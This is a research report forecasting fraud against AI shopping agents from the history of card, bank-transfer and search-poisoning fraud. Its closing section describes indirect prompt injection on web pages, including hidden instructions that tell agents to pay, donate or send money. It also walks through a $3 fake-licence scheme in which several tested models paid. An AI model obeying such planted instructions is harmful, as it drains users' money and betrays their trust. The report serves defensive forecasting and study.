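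Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) assessed the rule's first year for the Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule. It counted scams by payment date, adjusted for a yearly summer peak, and included only cases that victims reported within six months, to make recent months comparable with older ones. The monthly value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. Banks refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%.

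The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected banks to compare and looked instead at which banks improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This is consistent with liability changing banks' behaviour, because the worst performers had the most to lose. Some of those banks would probably have improved anyway, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one, but that can hardly explain falls as large as 94%.

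There is little sign that the expectation of refunds has made customers careless, as banks had warned it would. The regulator, the PSR (2026), reports that banks refunded 88% of eligible losses over the first 18 months and rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. But only about a quarter of consumers knew about the refund rule in early 2025, so carelessness could still grow as more people learn of it.

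Criminals may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that scams involving international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the increase offset a little over half of the £73 million fall. The true share is probably smaller, because the international figures count scams when banks close the case, and some of those scams began before the rule. Which? (2026) also points to sharp growth in scam transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either, though these cost only £9.2 million in 2025.

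In the latest figures, authorised fraud losses rose from £257.5 million in the first half of 2025 (UK Finance, 2025) to £316 million in the first half of 2026 (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026). Cases rose by 25% to 138,345. Late reports of old investment scams can explain some of the extra losses, but they explain less of the growth in cases. This is because about 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which buyers notice fairly soon that nothing has arrived. There were also more than twice as many cases in which the victim paid a fee or deposit for something that never materialised.

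Frontier Economics found that the number of scam payments was rising again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in scams involving smaller sums. The rise came about six months after the rule began, whereas card criminals in Britain took two years to recover from strong authentication. But the PSR counted 6% fewer eligible claims in the first quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025, so the rule may still be holding back the domestic fraud it covers. According to its roadmap (PSR, 2026), the regulator planned to begin a formal consultation on the rule's future in December 2026.

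### The American rule

In the United States, federal law requires banks to refund most transfers that a criminal makes without the customer's permission, but generally not transfers that a criminal tricks the customer into making. Zelle, which large American banks launched in 2017, sends money between accounts within minutes. Since 2023 its own rules have required banks to refund some customers who paid an impostor, such as someone posing as their bank. American banks usually don't have to refund a customer who uses Zelle to pay a dishonest seller for a drill, while British banks usually must if the customer paid by Faster Payments.

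This gives American banks, especially those receiving the money, less reason to stop a payment that a customer has approved. National totals can't show how much difference that makes, because people who expect no refund are also less likely to report the fraud. The variation among British banks is better evidence about incentives. The American rule also matters for agents because it depends on who authorised the transfer, which is harder to determine when software initiated it.

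### Who can approve a payment

As technical checks improved, criminals turned to tricking the people who could approve payments. In 2020, British customers sent criminals about twice as much through internet and mobile banking as criminals stole by breaking into accounts. By 2025 they sent more than five times as much, £520 million against £97 million. Some of these scams would have grown even without better checks, but the change has made a customer's approval much weaker evidence that a payment is safe. PYMNTS's *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026) encourages banks to look more closely even at payments with a valid login or the customer's approval.

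An AI agent that can pay without asking holds some of the user's authority to make payments. A criminal who deceives it doesn't need the user's password or phone, and the payment will look legitimate to the bank. Where the user still approves each purchase, as in ChatGPT Wallet, the agent has less power, but it still picks the seller, and a purchase scam works by getting the buyer to pick a fake one. A payee name check would not help, because the money would go to the fake shop the agent chose.

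The best reason to doubt that criminals will turn to agents while they can still deceive users is that users have more authority than their agents. An agent with a $200 limit can lose only $200, but its user can raise the limit, empty a savings account or take out a loan. British purchase scams took an average of £671 in 2025, compared with nearly £15,000 for investment scams. Victims of romance scams made almost ten payments each, as the criminal gained their trust and asked for more.

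British customers can let a company take varying amounts from their account within limits they set once, an arrangement much like an agent's mandate. Open Banking reports less fraud on these variable recurring payments than on single ones. The comparison slightly understates the risk to shopping agents, because many of these payments have moved money between a customer's own accounts, while a shopping agent has to pay strangers. If agents do become targets, criminals are therefore more likely to start with purchase scams than with stealing life savings, and the early signs would be many small losses.

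## How criminals learned to poison search results

Search poisoning means manipulating a search engine so that a fraudulent or malicious page ranks high. It is also called SEO poisoning, after search engine optimisation, the practice of helping pages rank well. Of all the past cases, it is the closest to agent-targeted scams, because the criminal manipulates a system that usually determines which sellers online shoppers see. One success reaches everyone who searches for the same thing, whereas a caller who poses as a bank has to persuade each customer separately. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011) describes a single attack that spanned more than 5,000 web domains and drew over 81,000 visits. The main difference from agents is that, with search poisoning, a person still looks at the page and decides whether to pay.

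### Borrowing a good reputation

Search engines rank a page partly by its words and partly by how many other sites link to it. A new fake shop has no such links, so criminals break into sites that already rank well. Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013), in *Juice*, explain the method with a criminal who wants to profit from a sudden interest in volcanoes:

1. The criminal breaks into a website, often through outdated blogging software, and installs a program there.
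2. A search engine's crawler, which collects pages for the engine to rank, visits the site. The program recognises the crawler and gives it a page full of text about volcanoes, with links to other hacked sites.
3. The search engine counts those words and links in the page's favour and ranks it high.
4. Someone searches for "volcano" and clicks on the result. The program sends them to a scam, such as fake antivirus software that charges for removing viruses that don't exist.
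5. Anyone who types in the site's address gets the original page, so the owner sees nothing wrong.

Researchers call this trick cloaking. Cloaking and owners' inaction both help hacked sites stay useful to criminals for months. When Wang and colleagues told nearly 70 owners that their sites were infected, only seven removed the infection.

Universities make especially good hosts because many sites link to them. In 2010, American university addresses made up 6% of the hacked sites that sent searchers to illegal pharmacies, but 35% of those sites' total visibility (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, 2011). The visibility score was based on how often and how high each site appeared in search results. The most visible 1% of hacked sites accounted for about a third of total visibility.

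### Selling the visitors

The people who hack the sites usually don't run the shops. Since at least 2005, much of this trade has worked through affiliate programmes. The programme designs the shop, takes the payments and ships the goods, while independent advertisers, called affiliates, bring in visitors, for example through spam email or poisoned search results. An affiliate typically earns 40% of each drug sale, according to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012).

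Many hacked sites send their visitors through a traffic broker, an intermediate site that forwards them to a shop. If the shop closes, the criminal can point the broker at another one without touching the hacked sites. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) found that about 61% of brokers served a single pharmacy and a third served several. The brokers were also concentrated in a few hosting networks, with only seven networks carrying more than ten brokers each day.

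Visitors from hacked search results were valuable to online pharmacies. In their 2011 study, Leontiadis and colleagues estimated that these results drew about 20 million visits a month, and that the pharmacies' payment pages received about 640,000. If everyone who reached a payment page bought something, about 3% of visitors became customers. If only one in ten did, the rate was 0.3%, or 64,000 sales a month. The researchers considered these figures lower bounds, but some buyers probably came from spam email or returned on their own, so the true rate could be lower. Still, an earlier study estimated that the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent at least a fifth of all spam at its peak, generated only about 2,100 sales a month.

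### How much the criminals captured

For the 2011 study, researchers ran 218 drug-related Google searches a day for nine months and followed the top 64 results of each. About a third of the results were hacked pages that redirected visitors to illegal pharmacies. Among the top ten results, which get nearly all the clicks, the share was about a quarter. In the first six months, the results included 2,129 illegal pharmacies and only nine legitimate ones.

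These shares probably overstate the problem for drug searches in general, because the researchers collected the search phrases from hacked pages, where criminals had put the phrases they wanted to rank for. But in the 2014 follow-up, redirects were the most common type of result even for innocent searches such as "prozac side effects", so the victims included people who weren't looking for illegal drugs.

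The follow-up covered April 2010 to September 2013. Redirects rose from about 30% of results in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, then declined. Some of the rise may come from changes in measurement, since the researchers had to use fewer searches from late 2011 and improved their detection of redirects in April 2012.

Poisoning on this scale didn't require a large operation. Wang and colleagues infiltrated a botnet of hacked websites and watched it for nine months from October 2011. It had 695 active sites on average, whereas spam botnets had tens or hundreds of thousands of computers. Yet it could raise its sites' rankings for thousands of search terms within 24 hours, and between April and June 2011 it seems to have been the main source of poisoned results for trending searches on Google. The researchers counted its sites only after that peak, so it may have been larger then, though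 537 of the 1,497 sites they eventually found also appeared in their data from the spring and summer of 2011.

### Demoting pages and cleaning sites

Google can push poisoned pages down its rankings. In February 2011 it changed its ranking method to demote low-quality pages, and redirects fell by about 2 percentage points. But by June they were about 15 points more common than in April. The defence worked for roughly three months, far less time than strong authentication held back British card criminals.

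Between October 2011 and March 2012, Google also gradually stopped telling websites what a visitor had searched for. The programs on hacked sites had used that information to decide whom to redirect. Redirects still rose by about another 10 points, perhaps because Google had announced the change well in advance to help honest sites.

Redirects finally declined in 2013, after the main browsers had begun to hide search terms too. Direct links to illegal pharmacies became more common at the same time, which suggests that criminals were switching from one method to the other. It is unclear whether they earned less.

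Cleaning hacked sites worked no better. Leontiadis and colleagues found that the median time a hacked site stayed in the results and kept redirecting visitors fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 in late 2013. But the number of hacked sites per 100 search results rose from about one to nearly four by late 2012, so criminals more than replaced the sites they lost.

These figures describe search results, not income. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) provides evidence about sales from a study of 52 poisoning campaigns that sold counterfeit luxury goods. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the researchers could place two test orders a week apart and use the difference between the numbers to count the orders placed in between. This count is an upper limit on sales because the shops assigned order numbers before customers paid.

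One campaign's poisoned results largely disappeared from the top 100 in December 2013, perhaps because Google demoted the pages or the criminals gave up on them. Its orders soon slowed, and its shops later stopped processing payments. Another campaign had almost no results in the top ten for most of March 2014, but its orders stayed high while it kept hundreds in the top 100. Demotion can evidently reduce income, but a search engine may have to push the pages far down the results. Warning labels had little chance to help because Google marked only about 2.5% of the poisoned results as hacked.

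### Cutting off the banks

A shop that takes cards needs a bank to collect its payments, and few banks accept sellers of counterfeit or illegal goods. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced spam-advertised drugs, software and copies of luxury goods from the email to the bank. The researchers analysed 969 million spam emails, linked the advertised shops to affiliate programmes, and bought goods from the shops by card to identify the bank that received each payment (Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, *Show Me the Money*). Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods (Virus Bulletin, *95% of spam monetized through three banks*, 2011). That percentage depends heavily on which programmes sent the most spam, and the researchers made only 76 purchases. They studied email, but programmes of this kind also bought search traffic.

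A criminal can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks. Banks also usually withhold about 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. When a bank closes the account, the seller often forfeits that money, which may exceed $1 million.

Late in 2011, owners of software and drug brands began to use this weakness systematically. They bought counterfeits of their own products, identified the bank that received the payment, and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank if it didn't act. To measure the effect, McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for about two years, making 429 successful purchases through 30 banks. Each time a programme stopped using a payment account, they recorded what happened to their next purchases:

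| Next purchase | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced programmes to change banks, but programmes became unable to take the researchers' payments almost as often without a complaint. Among software sellers, purchases ended more often after a complaint (6 of 16 accounts, compared with 8 of 44 without one), while among drug sellers they ended slightly less often. The numbers are small, and some sellers may have refused the orders because they suspected a test.

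The sellers' messages to each other are stronger evidence. In November 2011, one software programme told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later another post reported, with some exaggeration, that every counterfeit software programme had closed. Two programmes had kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products and selling other brands. Several tried PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without success. The software campaign worked better, probably because one large manufacturer pursued every programme and complained again whenever a programme found a new bank.

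Drug sellers had more money and more ways to adapt. Some replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent to give the brand's owner less reason to complain. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. In 2010, about 90% of drug payments carried the correct business code, but by mid-2012 nearly 70% carried a false one. Some sellers demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, but this also drove away real customers. One affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were being completed.

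Payment complaints seem to have reduced counterfeit software sales for at least eight months, up to mid-2012, when the study's data end. They cost drug sellers money but didn't close most of them down. They evidently didn't make search poisoning unprofitable either, because redirects to illegal pharmacies kept rising until late 2012, about a year after the complaints began.

The botnet's history also suggests that criminals poison search results more when doing so earns them more. Its operator was most active while fake antivirus software sold well. After that market suffered a large setback, the operator tried several less lucrative schemes, including counterfeit software, but was never as active again. Google's ranking changes in the same year may have contributed to the decline.

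### Poisoned results and false adverts since then

Illegal pharmacies still used hacked sites a decade after the first studies. Fittler, Paczolai and colleagues (2022) searched Google for four erectile dysfunction drugs and found hacked links for at least one of them in each of the 12 European countries they checked, according to the University of Pécs' *How illegal pharmaceutical distributors are poisoning online search results*. Bevendorff et al. (2024) followed search results for a year and concluded that ranking updates helped for a while but that search engines seemed to be losing to spam. Much of that spam is poor product reviews, not fraud. No later study seems to have repeated the long daily measurements of 2010 to 2013, so it is unclear whether poisoning is now more or less common than at its peak.

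Criminals can also pay for a high position. In 2011, Google paid $500 million to settle an American case over adverts from unlicensed pharmacies, and it now has checks to keep such adverts out. Those checks gave illegal pharmacies another reason to use hacked sites. Other criminals get past the checks by hijacking advertisers' accounts or posing as honest businesses. In 2025, some bought Google adverts that led to the real websites of companies such as Netflix and Bank of America. They altered the links so that each site's own search page displayed a false support number, and a customer who checked the web address would have found nothing wrong.

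Many recent schemes steal logins instead of selling goods. In 2025, criminals made false payroll pages rank high on Google, collected employees' passwords, and had the employees' wages paid into other accounts. Others used poisoned results and adverts to spread infected copies of PuTTY and WinSCP, two free programs popular with network administrators. Early in 2026, Microsoft found criminals stealing passwords by using poisoned results to offer fake versions of the software employees use to connect to their company's network.

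These schemes don't need a bank to process card payments for a dubious shop, so the complaints that hurt counterfeit software sellers would not have stopped them. The criminals still need accounts to receive diverted wages, or buyers for the passwords, but they can spread that business across many more accounts and buyers than the three banks of 2011. Fake shops are still vulnerable to payment complaints, whether a search engine or an AI assistant recommends them.

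## Deciding which lessons carry over to AI agents

Criminals attacked card payments, bank accounts and search results by different methods and in different decades, so a pattern that appears in all three is more likely to apply to AI agents than one that appears in only one.

| | Online card payments | Mobile banking and instant payments | Search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What opened the channel | Web shops took card numbers from the mid-1990s | Banks put accounts online and on phones; British transfers became instant in 2008 | Shoppers came to rely on search results to find sellers |
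| First fraud | Probably soon after the first web shops | Stolen passwords, early in online banking | Unclear, but no later than 2005 |
| Organised fraud | Forums for stolen cards, 2001–2002 | Eurograbber, 2012; many kits for rent by 2025 | Affiliate programmes, since at least 2005 |
| Scarce resource | Ways to turn card numbers into cash; later, one-time codes | The customer's approval | Banks that would take the shops' payments |
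| Who bore the loss | Mostly online merchants | Banks, or customers who had approved the payment | Buyers and brand owners |
| What reduced it | Strong authentication | Approval in the bank's app, payee name checks, compulsory refunds | Complaints that cost sellers their bank accounts |
| Where crime went next | Many small frauds using codes coaxed from cardholders | Dishonest sellers, international transfers | Generic drugs, direct links, adverts, fake login pages |

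Criminals adapted quickly when they could use methods they already knew. British online card fraud jumped within a year after chip cards arrived, scam payments were rising again about six months after the refund rule, and search poisoners recovered from Google's ranking change in about three months. Criminals seem to have taken years to build a specialised trade around an unfamiliar channel.

The most effective defences took away something that criminals found hard to replace, such as control of the customer's phone or a bank willing to handle payments for counterfeit software. Removing web addresses and hacked sites achieved little because they were easy to replace. Defences also tended to come from whoever lost money to the fraud. Search fits that pattern less well, because Google changed its rankings even though it probably lost little when somebody bought fake pills.

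Criminals seem to go after whichever is easier to fool, people or software. Card and bank criminals turned to tricking people once technical checks improved, but search poisoners fooled software from the start and kept doing it for years. The card and bank cases therefore don't show that people are always the easier target.

### Which conditions hold for agents

Some of these patterns depended on the time it takes to deceive people. A criminal who wants one-time codes has to talk each cardholder into giving one up. Deceiving agents takes much less work, because a criminal can show the same text to thousands of them. The time needed to deceive people therefore no longer limits fraud against agents that pay without asking, though it still partly limits fraud where the user must approve each purchase.

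The search case is a better guide than the card case to how repairs to agents will go. Slow repair mattered a great deal with cards, but providers can update agents within hours, which helps defenders. Google could also change its rankings for everyone at once, yet criminals soon recovered. A quick repair to an agent that blocks one wording of an attack likewise leaves criminals free to try another.

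For now, payments by AI agents are mostly reversible. ChatGPT Wallet runs on ordinary card networks, so complaints to a fake shop's bank should still work. They would stop working if agents began to pay strangers by instant transfer or cryptocurrency.

Card fraud also exploited gaps between institutions, moving to countries without chip terminals and to merchants outside Europe's rules. A few companies supply the popular AI agents, so a good defence can reach most users quickly, but a mistake by one large provider could expose far more people than a mistake by one bank. The agents also deal with many shops and websites of uneven quality, so criminals will still find weak merchants.

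### Two crime waves that did not arrive

The three cases are all crimes that happened. To correct for that bias, a forecaster can look for warnings that came to little.

In 2006, Heydt-Benjamin, Bailey and colleagues showed in *Vulnerabilities in First-Generation RFID-enabled Credit Cards* that American contactless cards sent the owner's name, and often the card number and expiry date, to any reader that queried them. The researchers' homemade device cost about $150. Bevel reported their group's warning that someone with a scanner in a crowded subway station might collect card details from passers-by.

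Six years and a hundred million users later, the head of an industry group said the group had seen no documented case of this kind of fraud, according to PaymentsJournal's *Cyber pickpocketing cause for concern or more sound and fury*. An industry group has reasons to be reassuring, but later evidence supports the claim. According to Cavaglieri's *Contactless cards explained*, UK Finance said in February 2026 that it knew of no recorded case of a criminal walking around in public with a card reader and taking payments. In 2024, contactless payments made up three-quarters of British card transactions but 7% of card fraud losses. Some thefts of card details may have gone unnoticed, since victims often don't know how a criminal got their number.

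In 2015 the consumer group Which? showed that contactless skimming worked by copying a card's number and expiry date and using them to order a £3,000 television. But in its tests the card had to touch the reader, and a thief who wanted to take payments directly would also need a retailer's card reader and an account to receive the money. Other criminals were selling stolen card numbers in bulk for a few dollars each, so hardly anyone had a reason to skim cards one at a time from people's pockets.

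Experts made firmer predictions about phone worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from phone to phone. Immediately after researchers reported the first one, Cabir, in June 2004, experts predicted a wave of malicious software for phones, according to Naraine's *Cell Phone Viruses* (2005). A director at the security company Symantec expected serious trouble in two to five years, or between 2006 and 2009, according to Route Fifty's *Cyber Eye* (2004).

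By 2009 there had been no large outbreak of mobile phone viruses. Researchers writing in *Science* said this was because only smartphones were vulnerable, and they ran several different operating systems. One of the researchers said in *Scientists predict mobile phone viruses will pose a serious threat* (2009) that outbreaks could reach epidemic proportions once a single system became common enough. Android has since become the world's most popular operating system, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, but no worm seems to have infected most Android phones.

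Cabir spread over Bluetooth, and victims had to accept and install it. Securelist explained that Bluetooth's short range meant an outbreak needed many people in a small space. Phones also held little worth stealing in 2004. When banks began texting codes to phones, criminals attacked the phones, but mainly by persuading people to install something. Eurograbber came in 2012, three years after the end of Symantec's window. Serious phone crime did eventually arrive, but later than predicted and by a different method.

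*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) proposes treating a new cybercrime like a start-up, by asking what lets it begin, what lets it grow and what limits it. Contactless theft and phone worms could both begin, but neither grew into a good business. An experiment in which an agent obeys a hidden instruction, like the $150 card reader, shows that a crime can begin but not that it will grow.

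Fraud against agents faces fewer of the obstacles that held those crimes back. A criminal doesn't have to stand near an agent, and many agents already run on the same few models. The remaining obstacle is competition from easier crimes. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that people describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated and have incentives to do so even when the events are ordinary. Forecasters who read such accounts may expect ingenious attacks on agents and give too little weight to simple frauds such as fake shops.

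### What criminology adds

In 1979, the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory. In their account, a theft or assault requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet at a time and place with no capable guardian, meaning anyone whose presence would prevent the crime. They used the theory to explain why American crime rose after the Second World War while incomes and education improved. More people spent the day away from home, leaving more houses empty, and televisions and other valuables had become light enough to carry off, so crime could rise even if no more people were inclined to commit it.

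Shopping agents change routines in a similar way, because users no longer look over a shop's website themselves. Unlike a burglar, who has to turn up while the house is empty, a fraudster can post a fake listing and wait weeks for an agent to find it. The theory implies that a forecaster should watch whether the remaining guardians (the agent's provider, the card network and the bank) take over the checks that users have stopped making, because fraud can grow if they don't.

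The theory also helps explain why blocking one crime need not cause another, since a second target may be less suitable or better guarded. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations tested for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of tests, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond what the project had protected, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime displaced was on average smaller than the amount prevented.

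CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a later review of studies up to March 2021, found signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies (55%) and diffusion in 30 of the 33 that looked for it (91%). The displacement figure conflicts less than it seems to with Guerette and Bowers's, because they counted individual tests rather than studies. A study that tested for five kinds of displacement and found one would count as one positive result out of five in their total, but as one out of one in the later review. The diffusion figure probably overstates how common diffusion is, because researchers who expected to find it were more likely to look for it.

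Most of these studies concern burglary and street crime, and they mainly measure whether crime moved to nearby streets. The later review found only one study in which criminals switched to a different kind of target, the form of displacement that matters most for agents. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely than casual offenders to find a substitute, and that evaluators could easily miss a move into internet fraud. But when Sweden introduced new identity checks for cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply and researchers found no sign that it had moved.

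Online criminals do switch methods when their old ones get harder to use. *Displacing big data*, by Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton, describes criminals who used to buy airline tickets with stolen cards. After merchants and banks got better at detecting those purchases, the criminals began to break into loyalty accounts and steal travel agencies' passwords for booking systems. They stayed in the airline ticket business but changed how they paid. By the same logic, the people best placed to start targeting AI agents are those who already run fake shops.

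In British payment figures, the growth in online card fraud after chip and PIN, and in international scams after the refund rule, offset at most about half of the losses that each defence prevented. This suggests that a forecaster who expects better protection of human customers to push fraud towards agents should assume that at most about half of the prevented losses will reappear, and that only some of those will fall on agents.

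### A starting estimate for organised fraud

Agent-targeted fraud would count as organised once unrelated criminals could buy tools or services made for cheating agents and were regularly using them to take money. The past cases give a rough idea of how long it takes to reach that point.

| Crime | Starting point | Organised crime appears | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online card fraud | Web shops, mid-1990s | 2001 | About 6 years |
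| Theft of texted bank codes | Banks text codes, 2000s | 2012 | 3 to 12 years |
| Search poisoning | Google's launch, 1998 | 2005 or earlier | At most 7 years |
| Walk-by contactless theft | British contactless cards, 2007 | No recorded case by early 2026 | More than 18 years |
| Mass phone worms | Cabir, 2004 | Not on the predicted scale | More than 20 years |

A forecaster who looked only at the crimes that became organised would start from a delay of six or seven years. If agents were a random fourth case, their delay would be equally likely to be shorter than all three, longer than all three, or in either of the two gaps between them. Organised fraud would then have a 75% chance of appearing within the longest of the three delays. Including the two failed predictions creates six possible positions, only three of which fall within that delay, so the chance drops to 50%. With seven failed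 predictions instead of two, it would be 27%.

The percentages mean little in themselves, because these cases are not a random sample and no complete list of predicted crime waves exists. But they show how much the answer depends on how hard the forecaster has looked for failures.

Six years is probably too long a delay to expect for agents, because the card forums of 2001 had to build a criminal market that now exists. How much time this saves is a matter of judgement. Halving the delay would put an organised trade in late 2029, three years after Meta released Muse in September 2026. The range should run from about one year, the time criminals took to move to methods they already knew, to about twelve, the longest delay in the table for a crime that did become organised. These dates assume that an organised trade forms at all. Fake shops that catch agents along with human shoppers don't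 need one and could become common within a year.

A forecaster should write this estimate down before considering the attacks on agents seen in 2025 and 2026, then use those attacks to revise it. Otherwise the forecaster may count the same evidence twice.

In hindsight, the dates look more certain than they are. CarderPlanet marks the start of organised card fraud partly because it became famous, and smaller groups were probably trading card numbers earlier. The starting point for agents is just as debatable, because Visa and its partners had completed hundreds of controlled purchases before Muse existed. Moving either end of a six-year delay by two years changes its length by a third.

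Criminals follow money, so a forecaster could also compare channels by how much money was passing through them when organised fraud appeared, rather than by how many years had passed. Calendar time may be the wrong measure for a technology that gained 10 million users in about six weeks. British online sales were £3.5 billion, or about $5 billion, in 2000, the year before CarderPlanet opened. If between one in a hundred and one in ten of Muse's first 10 million users made a single $200 purchase in those six weeks, they were spending at a rate of $170 million to $1.7 billion a year. Spending would have to double between one and a half and five times to reach $5 billion. That would happen between 2028 and 2031 if it doubles every year, or between 2027 and 2029 if it doubles every six months.

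This comparison is crude. Card thieves had victims in many countries, so the true threshold was higher than British sales alone, but other agents besides Muse also shop. The result is still close enough to late 2029 to keep the central estimate unchanged, and it is a reason to put less weight on the years after 2031.

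## Attacks on agents already seen

Attacks on agents in 2025 and 2026 are a reason to revise the central estimate of late 2029 for organised fraud, but some are stronger evidence than others. Hidden instructions on a web page prove only that someone attempted an attack. If a test agent obeys them, the attack can work on at least some models. Only a loss proves that a criminal made money, and few people have reported one.

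### Hidden instructions across the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made one of the first large searches for prompt injection on the open web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection in the pages and in the headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and a browser doesn't display. They found further matches through two search engines for internet-connected machines. About half of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The other 15,387, on 11,722 pages, were real instructions to AI systems.

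Prompt injections were rare in the Common Crawl sample, appearing on about one page in 124,000. Shopping sites were among the types with higher rates, even among fairly popular sites, so a shopping agent may encounter injections more often than that figure suggests.

Most of the injections are near-copies of each other. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of cases. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is only a request for random numbers. An injection can have more than one purpose, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

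| What the text asked an AI system to do | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Produce nonsense or otherwise malfunction | 8,894 | 58% |
| Leave personal or copyrighted material alone | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal that it is a bot | 3,096 | 20% |
| Drop its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Praise, cite or promote something | 1,521 | 10% |
| Reveal secrets or its own operating instructions | 13 | 0.1% |

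Khodayari and colleagues' classification has no category for payments. It classes requests for nonsense as offensive, but many of them probably come from site owners who want to spoil the data that AI companies collect. Of all the injections, 78% came from site operators, who planted them on their own sites. Comments and other user posts, which a criminal could use to plant a false review of a drill, account for only 1.4%.

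Much of this text is also too old to be aimed at shopping agents. Two-thirds of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then, about two years before Meta released Muse.

To test whether the injections work, the researchers gave 13 models 100 pages, each with a different injection, in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did worst, at 8%, when they received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that part of it was hidden. The two closed models followed it in 5 of 800 runs. Some of the low rates understate the models' vulnerability, because many raw pages were too long for them to process. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent able to make payments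 would have paid.

A search for known phrases misses instructions in other languages, in disguised spelling, in images and on pages behind a login. It also misses instructions that a site shows only to AI agents, much as search poisoners showed Google's crawler a different page. The researchers found that 99% of the injections were instructions to drop the model's current task, but this may partly reflect the phrases they searched for. A criminal who presents a payment as an ordinary step in the task might use none of those phrases, and a fake shop needs no hidden text. The number of injections has probably grown since the sample was collected. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

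Legitimate companies also plant instructions for AI agents. In December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud computing provider, had answered routine queries with a message for the developer's AI agent. The message asked for the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Alibaba Cloud said it had sent the message to counter suspected automated abuse and would stop sending such prompts. The developer sent none of the information, and there is no sign that anyone else's agent did.

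A detector could not have distinguished this message from an attempted theft by its contents. Checking the sender would not have helped either, because the message came from the company's own servers with a valid certificate. Forecasters who count planted instructions as attempted crimes will therefore overcount attempts, and an agent that obeys any well-known company will sometimes give away private data.

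### Pages that ask for payment

A few planted instructions do ask for money. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, which the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks published in March 2026, describes four attempts to make an agent:

- subscribe its user to a paid plan for an AI service
- donate through a payment link
- buy a pair of running shoes, advertised at $45
- send $5,000 to a PayPal account

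Another page told AI systems that a fake betting site was the official one. An advert for "military" glasses, with a false discount and invented comments, contained 24 hidden messages meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a reviewer in actual use. It rated severity by the instructions in the text, because its researchers could rarely see whether an agent followed them. As in the larger search, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%.

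In July 2026, another security company described a campaign that combined search poisoning with a payment request. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* explains how it was meant to work:

1. The criminal publishes instructions for a fake software package and fills the page with search terms, so that it ranks high when somebody has trouble installing the package.
2. A programmer asks an AI agent for help with a coding problem. The agent searches and opens the page.
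3. Text that people can't see presents a $3 licence as the way to fix an error. The page repeats the offer in the structured data that helps search engines understand a site.
4. An agent that can pay uses a card link or sends about $3 in cryptocurrency.
5. The page displays a fake licence key, so the purchase seems to have worked.

The page also showed human visitors the same payment options, so the criminal didn't have to rely on agents. A $3 charge is small enough that many victims would never notice it or wouldn't bother to report it.

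Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, and ran it on 26 models in a closed environment with no real money. Four of them paid: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these is its maker's latest model. The agent had no spending limit and was instructed to work independently, so the test shows roughly the worst case. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user would have had to approve the $3 payment.

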